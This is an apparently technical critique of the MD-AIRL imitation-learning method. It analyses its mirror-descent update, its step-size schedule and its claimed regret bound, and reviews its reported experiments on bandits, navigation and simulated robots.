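The first entry of the Shannon row comes from $0.7^{0.25}=0.915$, and the same calculation gives 0.669 and 0.562 for the other actions. Dividing each value by their sum, 2.146, gives the probabilities. The uniform policy contributes the same factor to all three values, so it cancels. If the estimate never changed and the learner reached every target, the Shannon policy would be (0.68, 0.21, 0.11) after ten rounds.

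A single bad estimate affects the two averages differently. Suppose the learner has reached (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the next estimate wrongly puts the third action at 0.001, with the other two raised in proportion. With $\eta=0.25$, the Shannon target for that action falls to 0.033 and the Tsallis target to 0.075. If the bad estimate is exactly zero, the Tsallis target is still 0.075, but the Shannon target is zero, however small the step size, because log 0 is minus infinity and so is any weighted average that includes it. The Shannon target then stays at zero in every later round with $\eta<1$. Softmax networks never output an exact zero, but they can output values so close to zero that one estimate changes the Shannon reward greatly.

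### What averaging cannot remove

Repeating the update produces a running average of all past estimates. With a constant step size $\eta$, the estimate from $k$ rounds ago has weight $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. If the errors in $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)$ are independent from round to round, averaging with $\eta = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviation of the error to 23% of its value for a single estimate.

The average may not converge to the expert's policy. Han and colleagues define the limit $\pi_*$ as the policy whose $\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)$ equals the long-run average of $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)$. Suppose the expert takes one of two actions with probability 0.10, and estimates of that probability alternate between 0.02 and 0.18, so their mean is correct. The Shannon update averages the log-odds of the two estimates, −3.89 and −1.52, to get −2.70, which corresponds to a probability of 0.063. The Tsallis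 update averages the probabilities and gets 0.10.

Smaller steps do not correct the Shannon result. With a constant $\eta$ of 0.25, the policy's probability of the rarer action ends up oscillating between 0.053 and 0.073, and as $\eta$ shrinks it settles at 0.063. The rarer action's reward is then 0.51 too low relative to the other's. The bias comes from the order of the arguments in the divergence. A policy that minimised the average of KL(estimate ‖ policy) would end at 0.10, but the update uses KL(policy ‖ estimate), which heavily penalises an action if even a few of the estimates give it a very low probability.

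Tsallis regularisation helps only if the estimates are right on average, and with a fixed set of demonstrations they usually aren't. If the demonstrations of the corridor expert contain one left press in 16 visits to cell 2, a model that fits them well will estimate the probability of a left press there as about 0.0625 in every round, instead of the true 0.149, and both kinds of average will settle near 0.0625. Like any averaging over rounds, mirror descent smooths out errors that change between rounds but not those that come from the demonstrations.

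*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) makes the same division. It applies mirror descent to the cost function, with a separate update for each time step, state and action. Its regret is at most the sum of three terms: one for the policy updates, one for the cost updates, and a statistical error from the finite number of expert samples. Better updates can reduce only the first two. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, also use mirror descent, but add a regulariser that expresses prior beliefs about the cost function. The regulariser adds information that the demonstrations lack, which can help if the beliefs are right.

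### MD-AIRL

Han and colleagues turn the update into an algorithm called *mirror descent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (MD-AIRL). It trains four neural networks: the learner's policy $\pi$, the estimated expert policy $\hat\pi$, a reward network with its matching target policy $\pi_\phi$, and a function $d(s)$ that scores states. Each round has four steps:

1. Train $d$ to tell the expert's states from the learner's, using $\sigma(d(s))$ as the discriminator, so that $d(s)$ is its log-odds.
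2. Train $\hat\pi$ with a second discriminator, which sees both state and action and has log-odds $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)+d(s)$. Only $\hat\pi$ changes in this step.
3. Fit the target policy, and with it the reward, by minimising $\eta_t D_\Omega(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\hat\pi)+(1-\eta_t)D_\Omega(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over states from both the expert's and the learner's trajectories.
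4. Improve the learner by regularised reinforcement learning on the new reward, with $d(s)$ added to it.

MD-AIRL needs two discriminators because the density ratio of a state-action pair has two parts, a ratio of how often each policy visits the state and a ratio of how often each takes the action there. AIRL's ideal score contains both parts until the learner matches the expert. In MD-AIRL, $d$ ideally learns the logarithm of the state-visit ratio, so $\hat\pi$ can equal the expert's policy even while the learner and the expert still visit different states.

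When training is imperfect, errors in $d$ cause errors in $\hat\pi$. Suppose that in some state the expert presses right with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.5. Both visit the state equally often, so $d$ should be 0, but the first discriminator estimates it as 0.5. The best $\hat\pi$ in step 2 then gives right a probability of 0.93 and left 0.07, instead of the expert's 0.90 and 0.10. These probabilities don't depend on the number of samples, so collecting more of the learner's data for the second discriminator would not help.

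The third step needs no conversion between policies and rewards, because the same network parameters determine both through closed-form formulas. For continuous actions, Han and colleagues use Gaussian policies. A geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the Shannon update works as before. An ordinary average of two Gaussians generally isn't Gaussian, so the Tsallis update uses the nearest Gaussian instead.

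With the Tsallis average, the estimate has little effect on the target unless it overlaps with the current policy. Suppose the current policy is centred at 0 and the estimate at 5, both with standard deviation 1, and $\eta=0.1$. The Shannon target is centred at 0.5. The Tsallis average has a large hump at 0 and a small one at 5, and its best-fitting Gaussian is centred at about 0.002.

### The step-size schedule

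MD-AIRL raises $\alpha_t=1/\eta_t$ by the same amount each round. Over a run, $\eta$ falls from 1 to 0.1 on three of the four simulated robots and from 1 to 0.05 on the ant. Because $\eta$ starts at 1, nothing limits the change in the first round, and the target is the latest estimate. In a run that ends at 0.1, $\eta$ falls to 0.5 a ninth of the way through and to 0.18 by the halfway point. It never reaches zero, so the final target is mostly an average of recent estimates. If the learner reaches each target, the last 22 rounds account for about 90% of the weight.

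Han and colleagues chose these values after comparing schedules on a small problem, in which a two-dimensional Gaussian policy follows unstable estimates of a Gaussian expert for 100 steps. With Shannon entropy, the policy's final divergence from the expert averaged 0.086 over ten runs when $\eta$ was fixed at 1, and 0.007 when $\eta$ fell from 1 to 0.1. Fixing $\eta$ at 0.2 gave 0.011. The difference between 0.007 and 0.011 is within the spread between runs, so the benefit came mainly from small steps, not the schedule's shape.

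A constant 0.2 failed with a Tsallis regulariser of $q=1.5$: all ten runs ended at almost the same high divergence, 1.21. This is consistent with the learner having fallen too far behind the estimate for the two to overlap, although the runs with $q=2$ did not fail this way.

In their experiments with single choices among many actions, Han and colleagues instead start at $\eta=2$ and end at 0.5. When $\eta$ is above 1, the weight on the current policy is negative and the target overshoots the estimate. From the uniform policy, with the estimate (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), one Shannon step at $\eta=2$ leads to (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). A second step with the same estimate and step size leads back to the uniform policy, and further steps would keep alternating between these two policies. With the Tsallis regulariser, the first step gives (1, 0, 0). Because $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 2, the target overshoots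 for the first third of training. After that, the update averages the current policy and the estimate.

In the code released with *Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the example commands for one robot, the hopper, use different settings from the paper. They end at $\eta=0.05$ instead of 0.1. They also set `gp_coeff`, an option missing from the paper's lists of hyperparameters, which is presumably the weight of a gradient penalty. The published results may have come from other commands, but if the experiments did use a gradient penalty, some of the method's stability may come from that.

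### The added state term

The reward that the learner receives in the fourth step is

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\,\psi_\phi(s,a)+d(s),$$

where $\psi_\phi$ is the reward belonging to the target policy and $\lambda$ is a positive coefficient. The learner's regulariser is $\lambda\Omega$. If $d$ is exact, the learner's objective is, up to scaling by the discount factor,

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner's states}\,\|\,\text{expert's states}).$$

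The first term rewards the learner for acting like the target, and the second rewards it for visiting the states the expert visits. Without the second term, a learner that left those states would get little useful guidance, since $\hat\pi$ is only a guess where the expert never went. As with RAIRL, the formula is exact for the policy on which the discriminator was trained, but not after the learner's policy changes.

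Han and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the added term makes the reward impure. A pure reward, $\psi_\phi$, has exactly one optimal policy, $\pi_\phi$. Adding $d(s)$ breaks this link because it makes some states more attractive than others, which changes which actions are worth taking. Han and colleagues say that a full solution would require treating all data as if it came from the learner's current policy, which might require a sophisticated sampling method.

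The impurity also weakens the method's central idea, because $\eta$ limits only the changes in $\psi_\phi$. The state term is a log density ratio that is estimated afresh in every round and enters the reward without this limit. The size of this effect depends on $\lambda$, which is 0.01 on three of the robots and 0.001 on the ant.

Suppose the target policy goes left or right with equal probability, left leads to state X and right to state Y, and everything after that is the same. The expert and the learner visit X and Y equally often, so $d$ should be 0 at both states. If the state discriminator outputs 0.51 at X instead of 0.50, then $d(X)=0.04$. With Shannon entropy and $\gamma=0.99$, a learner that fully optimises this reward goes left 51% of the time if $\lambda=1$, but 98% of the time if $\lambda=0.01$. The extra visits to X would lead the next round's discriminator to give X a lower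 score, so the reward could keep changing as the learner adapts to it, as in ordinary adversarial imitation.

If the learner eventually visits each state exactly as often as the expert, the correct $d$ is zero everywhere and the reward again has no state term. In practice some of the state term is likely to remain, and MD-AIRL includes it in the final reward. A new agent trained on that reward would also learn to favour states that the last discriminator happened to overrate.

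## What does the regret bound prove?

Han and colleagues claim that the mirror-descent update has regret of $O(1/T)$ over $T$ rounds, or at most a constant divided by $T$. *Regret* is the learner's average cost minus the average cost of the best single policy in hindsight. The claim is correct if every estimate of the expert is exact. But the method was motivated by the case where the estimates keep fluctuating. In that case, their results support only a bound of order $(\log T)/T$, and a lower bound in the paper they build on rules out $1/T$. Regret also measures cost against the estimated expert, so it can fall to zero while the policy is still wrong.

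### Regret in a two-action example

The cost of a policy in round $t$ is its discounted divergence from that round's estimate $\hat\pi_t$, over the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ that the learner visits:

$$f_t(\pi)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i D_\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\hat\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_i)\big).$$

The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\pi_t)-\min_{\pi}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\pi).$$

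Most work on online learning leaves out the factor $1/T$ and studies total regret. If average regret is of order $1/T$, total regret stays below a fixed number however long training lasts.

Suppose the earlier expert still chooses the rarer of two actions with probability 0.10, but each round's estimate of that probability is now 0.02 or 0.18, with equal chances and independently of earlier rounds. An error of 0.08 is typical for an estimate from about 16 recorded visits. With the $q=2$ Tsallis regulariser, the loss of a policy that takes the rarer action with probability $x$ is the squared distance between $x$ and the estimate. A policy that copies the expert has a loss of $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ in every round. Any other policy's loss is $(x-0.10)^2$ higher on average, so a learner that starts at $x=0.5$ has an expected excess loss of 0.16 in the first round.

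### Conditions on the step sizes

The theorems require two properties of the regulariser $\Omega$. It must be *strongly convex*, so that for some $\omega>0$

$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,q)\ge\frac{\omega}{2}\|p-q\|^2,$$

and its gradient must be *Lipschitz-continuous*, so that $\|\nabla\Omega(p)-\nabla\Omega(q)\|\le L\|p-q\|$ for some $L$. The first property makes different policies measurably different, and the second prevents a small change in the policy from causing a huge change in the reward. For the Tsallis regulariser, $\omega$ and $L$ are both 1.

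Han and colleagues prove that the policy converges to $\pi_*$, where $\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)$ is the long-run average of $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)$.

| Result | Estimates | Step sizes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Keep fluctuating | $\eta_t\to0$ and $\sum\eta_t=\infty$ | The expected divergence from $\pi_*$ tends to 0 if and only if the steps meet this condition. With $\eta_t=4/(t+1)$, it is $O(1/T)$. |
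| Proposition 1 | Keep fluctuating | $\sum\eta_t=\infty$ and $\sum\eta_t^2<\infty$ | The policy converges with probability 1. |
| Theorem 2 | Exact | $\sum\eta_t=\infty$ | The policy converges to the expert if and only if the steps meet this condition. With a constant step, the divergence shrinks geometrically. |

With noisy estimates, the steps must shrink because a constant step lets each new error move the policy by the same amount forever. But if they shrink too fast, the starting policy's influence never disappears. If $\eta_t=1/(t+1)^2$, for example, the steps add up to less than 1, and half of that influence remains after infinitely many rounds.

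These results closely follow three theorems about general online mirror descent in Lei and Zhou's *Convergence of Online Mirror Descent* (2018). Lei and Zhou assume that each round's training example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Han and colleagues instead allow "an arbitrary estimation algorithm", and this difference matters in the proof.

### Deriving the rates

In a single state, the update rule and the definition of the Bregman divergence give an exact formula for one round's progress towards $\pi_*$:

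$$D_\Omega(\pi_*\|\pi_{t+1})-D_\Omega(\pi_*\|\pi_t)=\eta_t\big\langle\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t),\,\pi_*-\pi_t\big\rangle+D_\Omega(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1}).$$

If the estimate $\hat\pi_t$ were exactly $\pi_*$, the inner product would equal $-\big(D_\Omega(\pi_*\|\pi_t)+D_\Omega(\pi_t\|\pi_*)\big)$, so the policy would move closer to $\pi_*$. A noisy estimate adds the term $\langle\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t),\,\pi_*-\pi_t\rangle$. This term averages to zero if the error in $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)$ has mean zero whatever the current policy is.

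The last term in the formula is the cost of moving. Strong convexity limits it to

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2\omega}\|\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)\|^2\le\frac{\eta_t^2}{\omega}\Big(\|\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)\|^2+\|\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)\|^2\Big).$$

By the Lipschitz condition, the first squared length on the right is at most $L$ times the same sum of two divergences. If $\eta_t\le\omega/(2L)$, it therefore cancels at most half of the progress. Writing $A_t$ for the expected value of $D_\Omega(\pi_*\|\pi_t)$ in the worst state, we get

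$$A_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta_t}{2}\Big)A_t+z\,\eta_t^2,\qquad z=\frac1\omega\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)\|^2.$$

Here $z$ measures the spread of the estimates. In the two-action example, both probabilities are off by 0.08, so $z=2\times0.08^2=0.0128$.

With a constant step, the two terms balance when $A=2z\eta$, and the bound can't fall below this value however many rounds follow. In the example, this floor is 0.0026 at $\eta=0.1$. The true long-run error also stays above zero, but at 0.00034, so the bound is loose by a factor of about eight.

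With $\eta_t=4/(t+1)$, multiplying the recurrence by $t(t+1)$ gives

$$t(t+1)A_{t+1}\le(t-1)t\,A_t+16z.$$

Each side has the same form one round apart, so we can add up the rounds from the first round $n$ at which the step is small enough:

$$A_T\le\frac{(n-1)n\,A_n}{(T-1)T}+\frac{16z}{T}.$$

The starting error fades as $1/T^2$ and the noise as $1/T$. After 1,000 rounds, the bound in the example is about 0.0002.

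If every estimate is exact, then $z=0$ and $A_T\le(1-\eta/2)^{T-1}A_1$ for a constant step. At $\eta=0.1$, this leaves at most 0.6% of the original divergence after 100 rounds. (One line of the proof, in *Appendices for Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has the factor $\eta/2$ instead of $1-\eta/2$. This is a misprint, since the final result uses the correct factor.)

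### Why noise adds a logarithm

To get from these rates to regret, we sum the excess costs over all rounds. For independent estimates, the expected excess cost of $\pi_t$ over $\pi_*$ in one state equals the expected value of $D_\Omega(\pi_t\|\pi_*)$. The theorems bound the divergence with its arguments in the other order, but under their assumptions the two divergences differ by at most a factor of $L/\omega$.

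With exact estimates and a constant step, the excess costs form a geometric series. The bounds on $A_t$ add up to at most $2A_1/\eta$, so the total regret stays finite and the average regret is $O(1/T)$, as Han and colleagues claim.

With noisy estimates and $\eta_t=4/(t+1)$, the excess cost in round $t$ is of order $1/t$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T$ grows like $\log T$, so the average regret is of order $(\log T)/T$. Han and colleagues claim $O(1/T)$ "even for the general case" and cite Proposition 1, but that proposition guarantees only that the policy converges and gives no rate. The step size $\eta_t=t^{-0.6}$ meets its conditions, but the excess cost and the average regret then fall only as the number of rounds to the power $-0.6$. Training a thousand times longer would divide the average regret by about 63, instead of the 1,000 that a $1/T$ rate would give.

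We can calculate the total exactly in the two-action example. With $\eta_t=1/t$, which also meets the proposition's conditions, the policy is the average of all estimates so far. The learner starts at 0.5.

| Rounds | Expected total regret, exact estimates | Expected total regret, noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.160 | 0.229 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.160 | 0.259 |

When the density estimates are exact, the learner incurs regret once, from its starting policy, and makes no further errors. Noisy estimates add another 0.029 to the total regret with every hundredfold increase in training, so the total has no fixed upper bound.

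A better choice of step sizes would not remove the logarithm. Lei and Zhou prove that when the noise persists and the steps shrink to zero, the expected divergence after $T$ rounds is at least a constant divided by $T$. Summed over the rounds, this is at least order $\log T$. The excess cost does not shrink to zero unless the steps do. Part (a) of Theorem 1 is a similar lower bound, but on the whole cost instead of the excess over $\pi_*$. It is trivial because the cost of any policy stays above a positive constant when the estimates keep fluctuating.

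Logarithmic regret is also the standard result for strongly convex costs. According to the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), ordinary gradient descent with steps $1/(\alpha t)$ has a total regret of at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1+\log T),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strong-convexity constant of the costs and $G$ is the largest gradient length. Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Mind the Duality Gap*, derive logarithmic bounds both for this method and for *follow-the-leader*, which in each round picks the policy that would have been best so far. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) describes the logarithmic rate as optimal for strongly convex costs.

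Hazan and Kale (2011), in *Beyond the regret minimization barrier*, proved that any algorithm can have an expected total regret of at least order $\log T$, even when the costs are random and strongly convex. This holds even if the algorithm sees each round's whole cost function afterwards rather than just a gradient. *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex* (2026) gives a related lower bound for every randomised algorithm.

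*Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) covers the noisy and exact cases with a single bound. For smooth, strongly convex costs, the total regret is at most a constant plus a multiple of $\log T$. That multiple is proportional to the variance of the noise plus a measure of how much the underlying costs drift between rounds. Without noise or drift, only the constant remains.

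The mistake has little practical effect, since $\log T$ is only about 7 after 1,000 rounds. Theorem 1's $1/T$ rate may also still hold for the *final* policy, even though it is wrong for average regret. The journal version, *Beyond the Regret Minimization Barrier* (Hazan and Kale, 2014), gives algorithms whose final solution is accurate to order $1/T$, improving on the $(\log T)/T$ previously obtained from regret bounds. Someone who only wants to use the trained policy cares more about its final error than about its average loss during training.

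### When the same error repeats

Theorem 1 can fail if the errors aren't independent from round to round. Suppose the first estimate in the two-action example is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, and every later estimate repeats it. The expected estimate in each round is still 0.10, so the formula gives a $\pi_*$ that matches the expert. But every run converges to 0.02 or 0.18, and the divergence from $\pi_*$ never falls below 0.0064.

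Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations is similar, because every round uses the same data. In their proof, Han and colleagues drop the inner product that noise adds, without stating when it averages to zero. Independent draws, as in Lei and Zhou, would justify that step, but an arbitrary estimation algorithm does not.

The theorem still holds if we treat the demonstrations as fixed and average only over what varies between rounds, such as the learner's samples. The limit $\pi_*$ is then the policy that the estimates settle around, rather than the expert. If the demonstrations lead to a policy that takes the rarer action with probability 0.02, a learner that reaches 0.02 has a cost of zero. Its average regret falls as $1/T$, as the theorem states, even though it takes the rarer action only a fifth as often as the expert does.

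More rounds of training don't close the gap between $\pi_*$ and the expert, which comes from the demonstrations, any bias in the estimator and, under Shannon entropy, averaging logarithms.

Theorem 2 has a related gap. Han and colleagues say it covers the case where the estimates converge to the expert, but in the proof they set the error to zero in every round. If the error's variance falls only as $1/t$, a constant step size brings back the logarithmic term in the regret bound.

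### Estimates that depend on the learner

MD-AIRL fits $\hat\pi_t$ with a discriminator trained on samples from the current learner, so the errors in $\hat\pi_t$ can depend on $\pi_t$. The dropped inner product therefore may not average to zero, even if the demonstrations are perfect.

Costs that depend on the learner's earlier choices are less of a problem for regret bounds than for convergence. *Sublinear Optimization for Machine Learning* (2010) proves that a randomised form of follow-the-leader has logarithmic total regret even with such costs. The textbook bound for gradient descent also holds for any sequence of costs. In a single state with the Tsallis regulariser, $\alpha=1$ and $G^2\le2$, so the total regret is at most $1+\log T$. The average regret after 1,000 rounds is then at most 0.008, however the estimates arise.

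However, such a bound can be satisfied without any learning. If the estimator always returns the learner's own policy, the cost is zero in every round and so is the regret, but the policy never changes. Strong regularisation pushes MD-AIRL's estimator toward the learner's own policy. When the learner and the expert visit states equally often, a discriminator that always outputs ½ corresponds to $\hat\pi_t=\pi_t$.

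### Rare actions

With Shannon entropy, the gradient $\nabla\Omega(\pi)=\log\pi+1$ isn't Lipschitz-continuous, because its slope, $1/\pi$, grows without bound as $\pi$ approaches zero. The divergence is also unbounded. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions fail at zero probability, and suggest restricting the policies so that no discrete action has zero probability and no continuous policy has too little entropy.

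This restores the assumptions, but the constants can be very large. If every action must have a probability of at least 0.01, then $\omega=1$ and $L=100$, measured in ordinary distance, and the proof requires $\eta_t\le0.005$. With $\eta_t=4/(t+1)$, the bound applies only from about round 800, or from about round 8,000 if the minimum probability is 0.001.

For continuous actions, Han and colleagues keep the standard deviation of each policy above 0.01. Two one-dimensional Gaussians with that standard deviation and means one unit apart have a KL divergence of 5,000.

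The restriction on the step size comes from the proof, not from mirror descent. With $\eta_t=1/t$, $\nabla\Omega$ at the policy is the average of the estimates' gradients $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)$, up to a constant in each state. If the errors are independent, the variance of that average is $1/T$ times the variance of one estimate. Strong convexity then gives $A_{T+1}\le z/(2T)$ without a Lipschitz condition and with a much smaller constant than 16.

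Rare actions still matter because, under Shannon entropy, a few estimates close to zero can make $z$, and therefore the error bound, very large.

### The step sizes in the experiments

MD-AIRL doesn't use the schedule $4/(t+1)$. On three of the simulated robots, its step size falls from 1 to 0.1 over the run. The hopper's run lasts a million environment steps, which is 1,000 rounds at the listed 1,000 steps per update. By then, $4/(t+1)$ would have fallen to 0.004.

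MD-AIRL also scales its schedule to the length of the run, so even a run of a million rounds would end with a step size of 0.1. The theorems concern a single sequence of step sizes that continues towards zero. For a run that ends at 0.1, the recurrence instead suggests a remaining error bound of about $2z\times0.1$, however long the run is.

A larger final step may still be sensible because it lets the policy follow an estimator that improves during training, while a step size of $4/(t+1)$ would give little weight to late improvements.

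In the bandit experiments, where the learner makes single choices among many actions, the step size falls from 2 to 0.5. The proof needs $\eta_t\le\omega/(2L)$, which is at most 0.5 for any regulariser because $\omega$ can't exceed $L$, so the schedule can meet the condition only in the last update, if at all. If the estimates' errors are independent, a constant step size of 0.5 reduces the error's standard deviation to 58% of a single estimate's. Han and colleagues say the bandit results match their convergence analysis, but the analysis doesn't cover this schedule.

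### Exact optimisation in every state

The theorems assume that reinforcement learning reaches each round's target policy exactly. Moving only part of the way toward the target does no lasting harm, since it acts like a smaller step. A small error that is always in the same direction is more serious, because the next update starts from the learner's actual policy, which includes that error.

Suppose that the estimates are exact, but reinforcement learning always leaves the probability of the rarer action 0.001 above its target. With a constant step of 0.1, the policy settles at 0.11 instead of 0.10. For any constant step, the error grows to 0.001 divided by the step size. With the schedule $4/(t+1)$, the probability is about 0.30 after 1,000 rounds and still rising, because the shrinking steps that average out noisy estimates also weaken the pull back towards the expert.

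The state term $d(s)$ in MD-AIRL's reward is a possible source of such errors, and the theorems leave it out.

Han and colleagues also assume that the learner's trajectory covers every state. No trajectory can do so when states are continuous, and the method then relies on the neural network to generalise. Even in a finite environment, a state that the learner first reaches after 1,000 steps has a weight of only 0.00004 in the cost at $\gamma=0.99$, so a policy could be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its regret.

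The regret formula also evaluates the best policy in hindsight on the states that the learner visited, rather than the states that policy would have reached itself. Suppose the learner falls off a cliff in the first step of every episode. Its regret then depends almost entirely on how well it imitates the estimated expert once it is at the bottom. A policy that never fell would get almost no credit for avoiding the cliff, because the formula evaluates it at the bottom too.

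## Did the mirror-descent method do better in experiments?

Han and colleagues compared MD-AIRL mainly with RAIRL, an earlier method that also builds its reward from a Bregman divergence. MD-AIRL had the better average in almost every comparison, but many of the differences are small relative to the spread between runs. MD-AIRL also differs from RAIRL in several ways besides the mirror-descent update, and no imitation experiment changes only the update.

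### Following an unstable estimate

The best evidence for small steps comes from Han and colleagues' comparison of step-size schedules on a small Gaussian problem with no environment or discriminator. The learner's policy starts centred at (0, 0), and the expert's is more concentrated and centred at (5, 3). A maximum-likelihood estimate of the expert's policy also starts from the learner's policy, and its learning rate is high enough to keep it fluctuating.

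When the step size is fixed at 1, the learner copies the latest estimate, so its final divergence from the expert measures the estimator's error. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Step size | Shannon | Tsallis, $q=1.5$ | Tsallis, $q=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 ± 0.080 | 0.222 ± 0.318 | 0.112 ± 0.168 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 ± 0.060 | 0.038 ± 0.046 | 0.061 ± 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.011 ± 0.009 | 1.212 ± 0.0001 | 0.018 ± 0.016 |
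| 1 falling to 0.1 | 0.007 ± 0.009 | 0.017 ± 0.012 | 0.021 ± 0.009 |
| 1 falling to 0.01 | 0.015 ± 0.015 | 0.021 ± 0.021 | 0.033 ± 0.019 |

Letting the step size fall from 1 to 0.1 reduced the average error by a factor of 5 to 13. With the Tsallis regularisers, the spread of the errors at step size 1 is larger than their average, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the improvement.

The theory predicts this result, because the errors change from round to round and don't depend on the learner. But the estimator was unstable by design. A lower learning rate would also have smoothed its fluctuations, and the experiment doesn't compare that with mirror descent.

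### Choosing among thousands of actions

In the next test, the expert makes a single choice among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 actions, with probabilities given by a softmax of random numbers. The table shows the learner's final divergence from the expert, multiplied by the number of actions, over five runs (lower is better).

| Actions | Regulariser | RAIRL | MD-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Shannon | 2.55 ± 1.59 | 2.28 ± 1.20 |
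| 100 | Tsallis, $q=2$ | 0.21 ± 0.13 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | Exponential | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| 100 | Cosine | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| 100 | Sine | 0.34 ± 0.25 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| 1,000 | Shannon | 140 ± 88 | 125 ± 61 |
| 1,000 | Tsallis, $q=2$ | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | Exponential | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.23 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | Cosine | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | Sine | 3.82 ± 3.46 | 1.07 ± 0.75 |
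| 10,000 | Shannon | – | – |
| 10,000 | Tsallis, $q=2$ | 4.95 ± 2.3 | 4.21 ± 0.2 |
| 10,000 | Exponential | 5.06 ± 2.4 | 4.97 ± 0.7 |
| 10,000 | Cosine | 0.21 ± 0.6 | 0.05 ± 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Sine | 8.12 ± 3.8 | 7.59 ± 1.0 |

MD-AIRL has the lower average divergence in all 14 pairs. The clearest gains are with the Tsallis and exponential regularisers at 1,000 actions, where it more than halves the divergence. At 10,000 actions, most of the averages are close, but MD-AIRL's results vary much less from run to run.

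The paper doesn't say what the ± figures in this table are. They can't all be standard deviations, because five non-negative numbers that average 0.21 can't have a standard deviation above 0.47, and the table gives 0.6. They may be confidence intervals.

The paper also doesn't report a score for a learner that ignores the demonstrations and picks actions uniformly. If the expert's random numbers came from a standard normal distribution, which the paper doesn't specify, that learner would score about 1.7 with the Tsallis regulariser. Both methods would then do worse than that learner at 10,000 actions.

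Han and colleagues say they restricted the sample size to 16, and *Appendices for Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists 16 as the batch size. If each update draws 16 new choices from the expert, the errors change every round and averaging can remove them. If the learner trains on the same 16 choices throughout, at least 984 of the 1,000 actions never appear in its data, and averaging over rounds cannot recover their probabilities. The batch-size entry suggests new draws, in which case the experiment would test how well the method handles fluctuating estimates, not how well it handles a shortage of demonstrations.

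The one-state experiment is the simplest comparison of the two methods because there is nothing for MD-AIRL's state discriminator to learn. With Shannon entropy, both methods then estimate the expert policy with a discriminator of the same form, whose log-odds are the log ratio of a modelled expert policy to the learner's policy, plus a constant. The main remaining difference is the mirror-descent step, and the gain is only about 11%, well within the spread of the results.

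The discriminators also differ with the other regularisers. For the Tsallis regulariser in this test, RAIRL's log-odds, as Jeon and colleagues define them, are twice the *difference* between the modelled and the learner's probabilities, plus a constant. Suppose the expert takes one of 1,000 actions with probability 0.002 and the learner takes it with probability 0.001. The correct log ratio is 0.69, so RAIRL's model would have to give that action 0.35 more probability than the learner does. It can do this for at most two actions, because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. MD-AIRL's estimator avoids this problem by using log probabilities with every regulariser. Its better Tsallis scores may therefore come from the estimator instead of the update.

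### Four goals

In the navigation task, a point starts near the centre of a plane, with a goal 6 units away in each of the four compass directions. Han and colleagues selected the expert's trajectories so that exactly a quarter of them reached each goal. To measure how evenly the learner divided its visits among the goals, they used the entropy of the goal frequencies, which can be at most $\log 4 = 1.386$.

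MD-AIRL had the higher entropy, but the plot's axis labels, 1.381 and 1.383, suggest that the difference was tiny. An entropy of 1.383 corresponds to reaching two of the goals 27% of the time each and the other two 23% each. For 1.381, the figures are 27.6% and 22.4%. A policy that chose the goals perfectly evenly would still score only about 1.381 on average over 300 test episodes and 1.383 over 500, because the counts rarely come out equal. Each method reached the four goals about equally often, and we can't tell from this test whether either did better.

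Han and colleagues also plotted the rewards for different actions at a point near one goal. Late in training, MD-AIRL's reward surface was flatter than the one estimated by adversarial training, and they argue that this reduces overfitting to unreliable signals. However, the flatness follows from the update rule. With Shannon entropy, subtracting the learner's regularisation term from the reward leaves the log ratio between the target policy and the learner's. A step size of 0.1 makes this log ratio a tenth as steep as the estimate's, whether or not the estimate is right.

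### Robots with 4 or 100 demonstrations

The largest set of experiments used four simulated robots: the hopper, the two-legged walker, the half-cheetah and the ant. The learners had either 4 or 100 episodes from a trained expert, and were tested with four values of the Tsallis parameter $q$, where $q=1$ corresponds to Shannon entropy. MD-AIRL had the higher average score over the last 100,000 steps in 30 of the 32 configurations, usually with less variation between runs. The published learning curves for the 4-episode case are averages over five runs.

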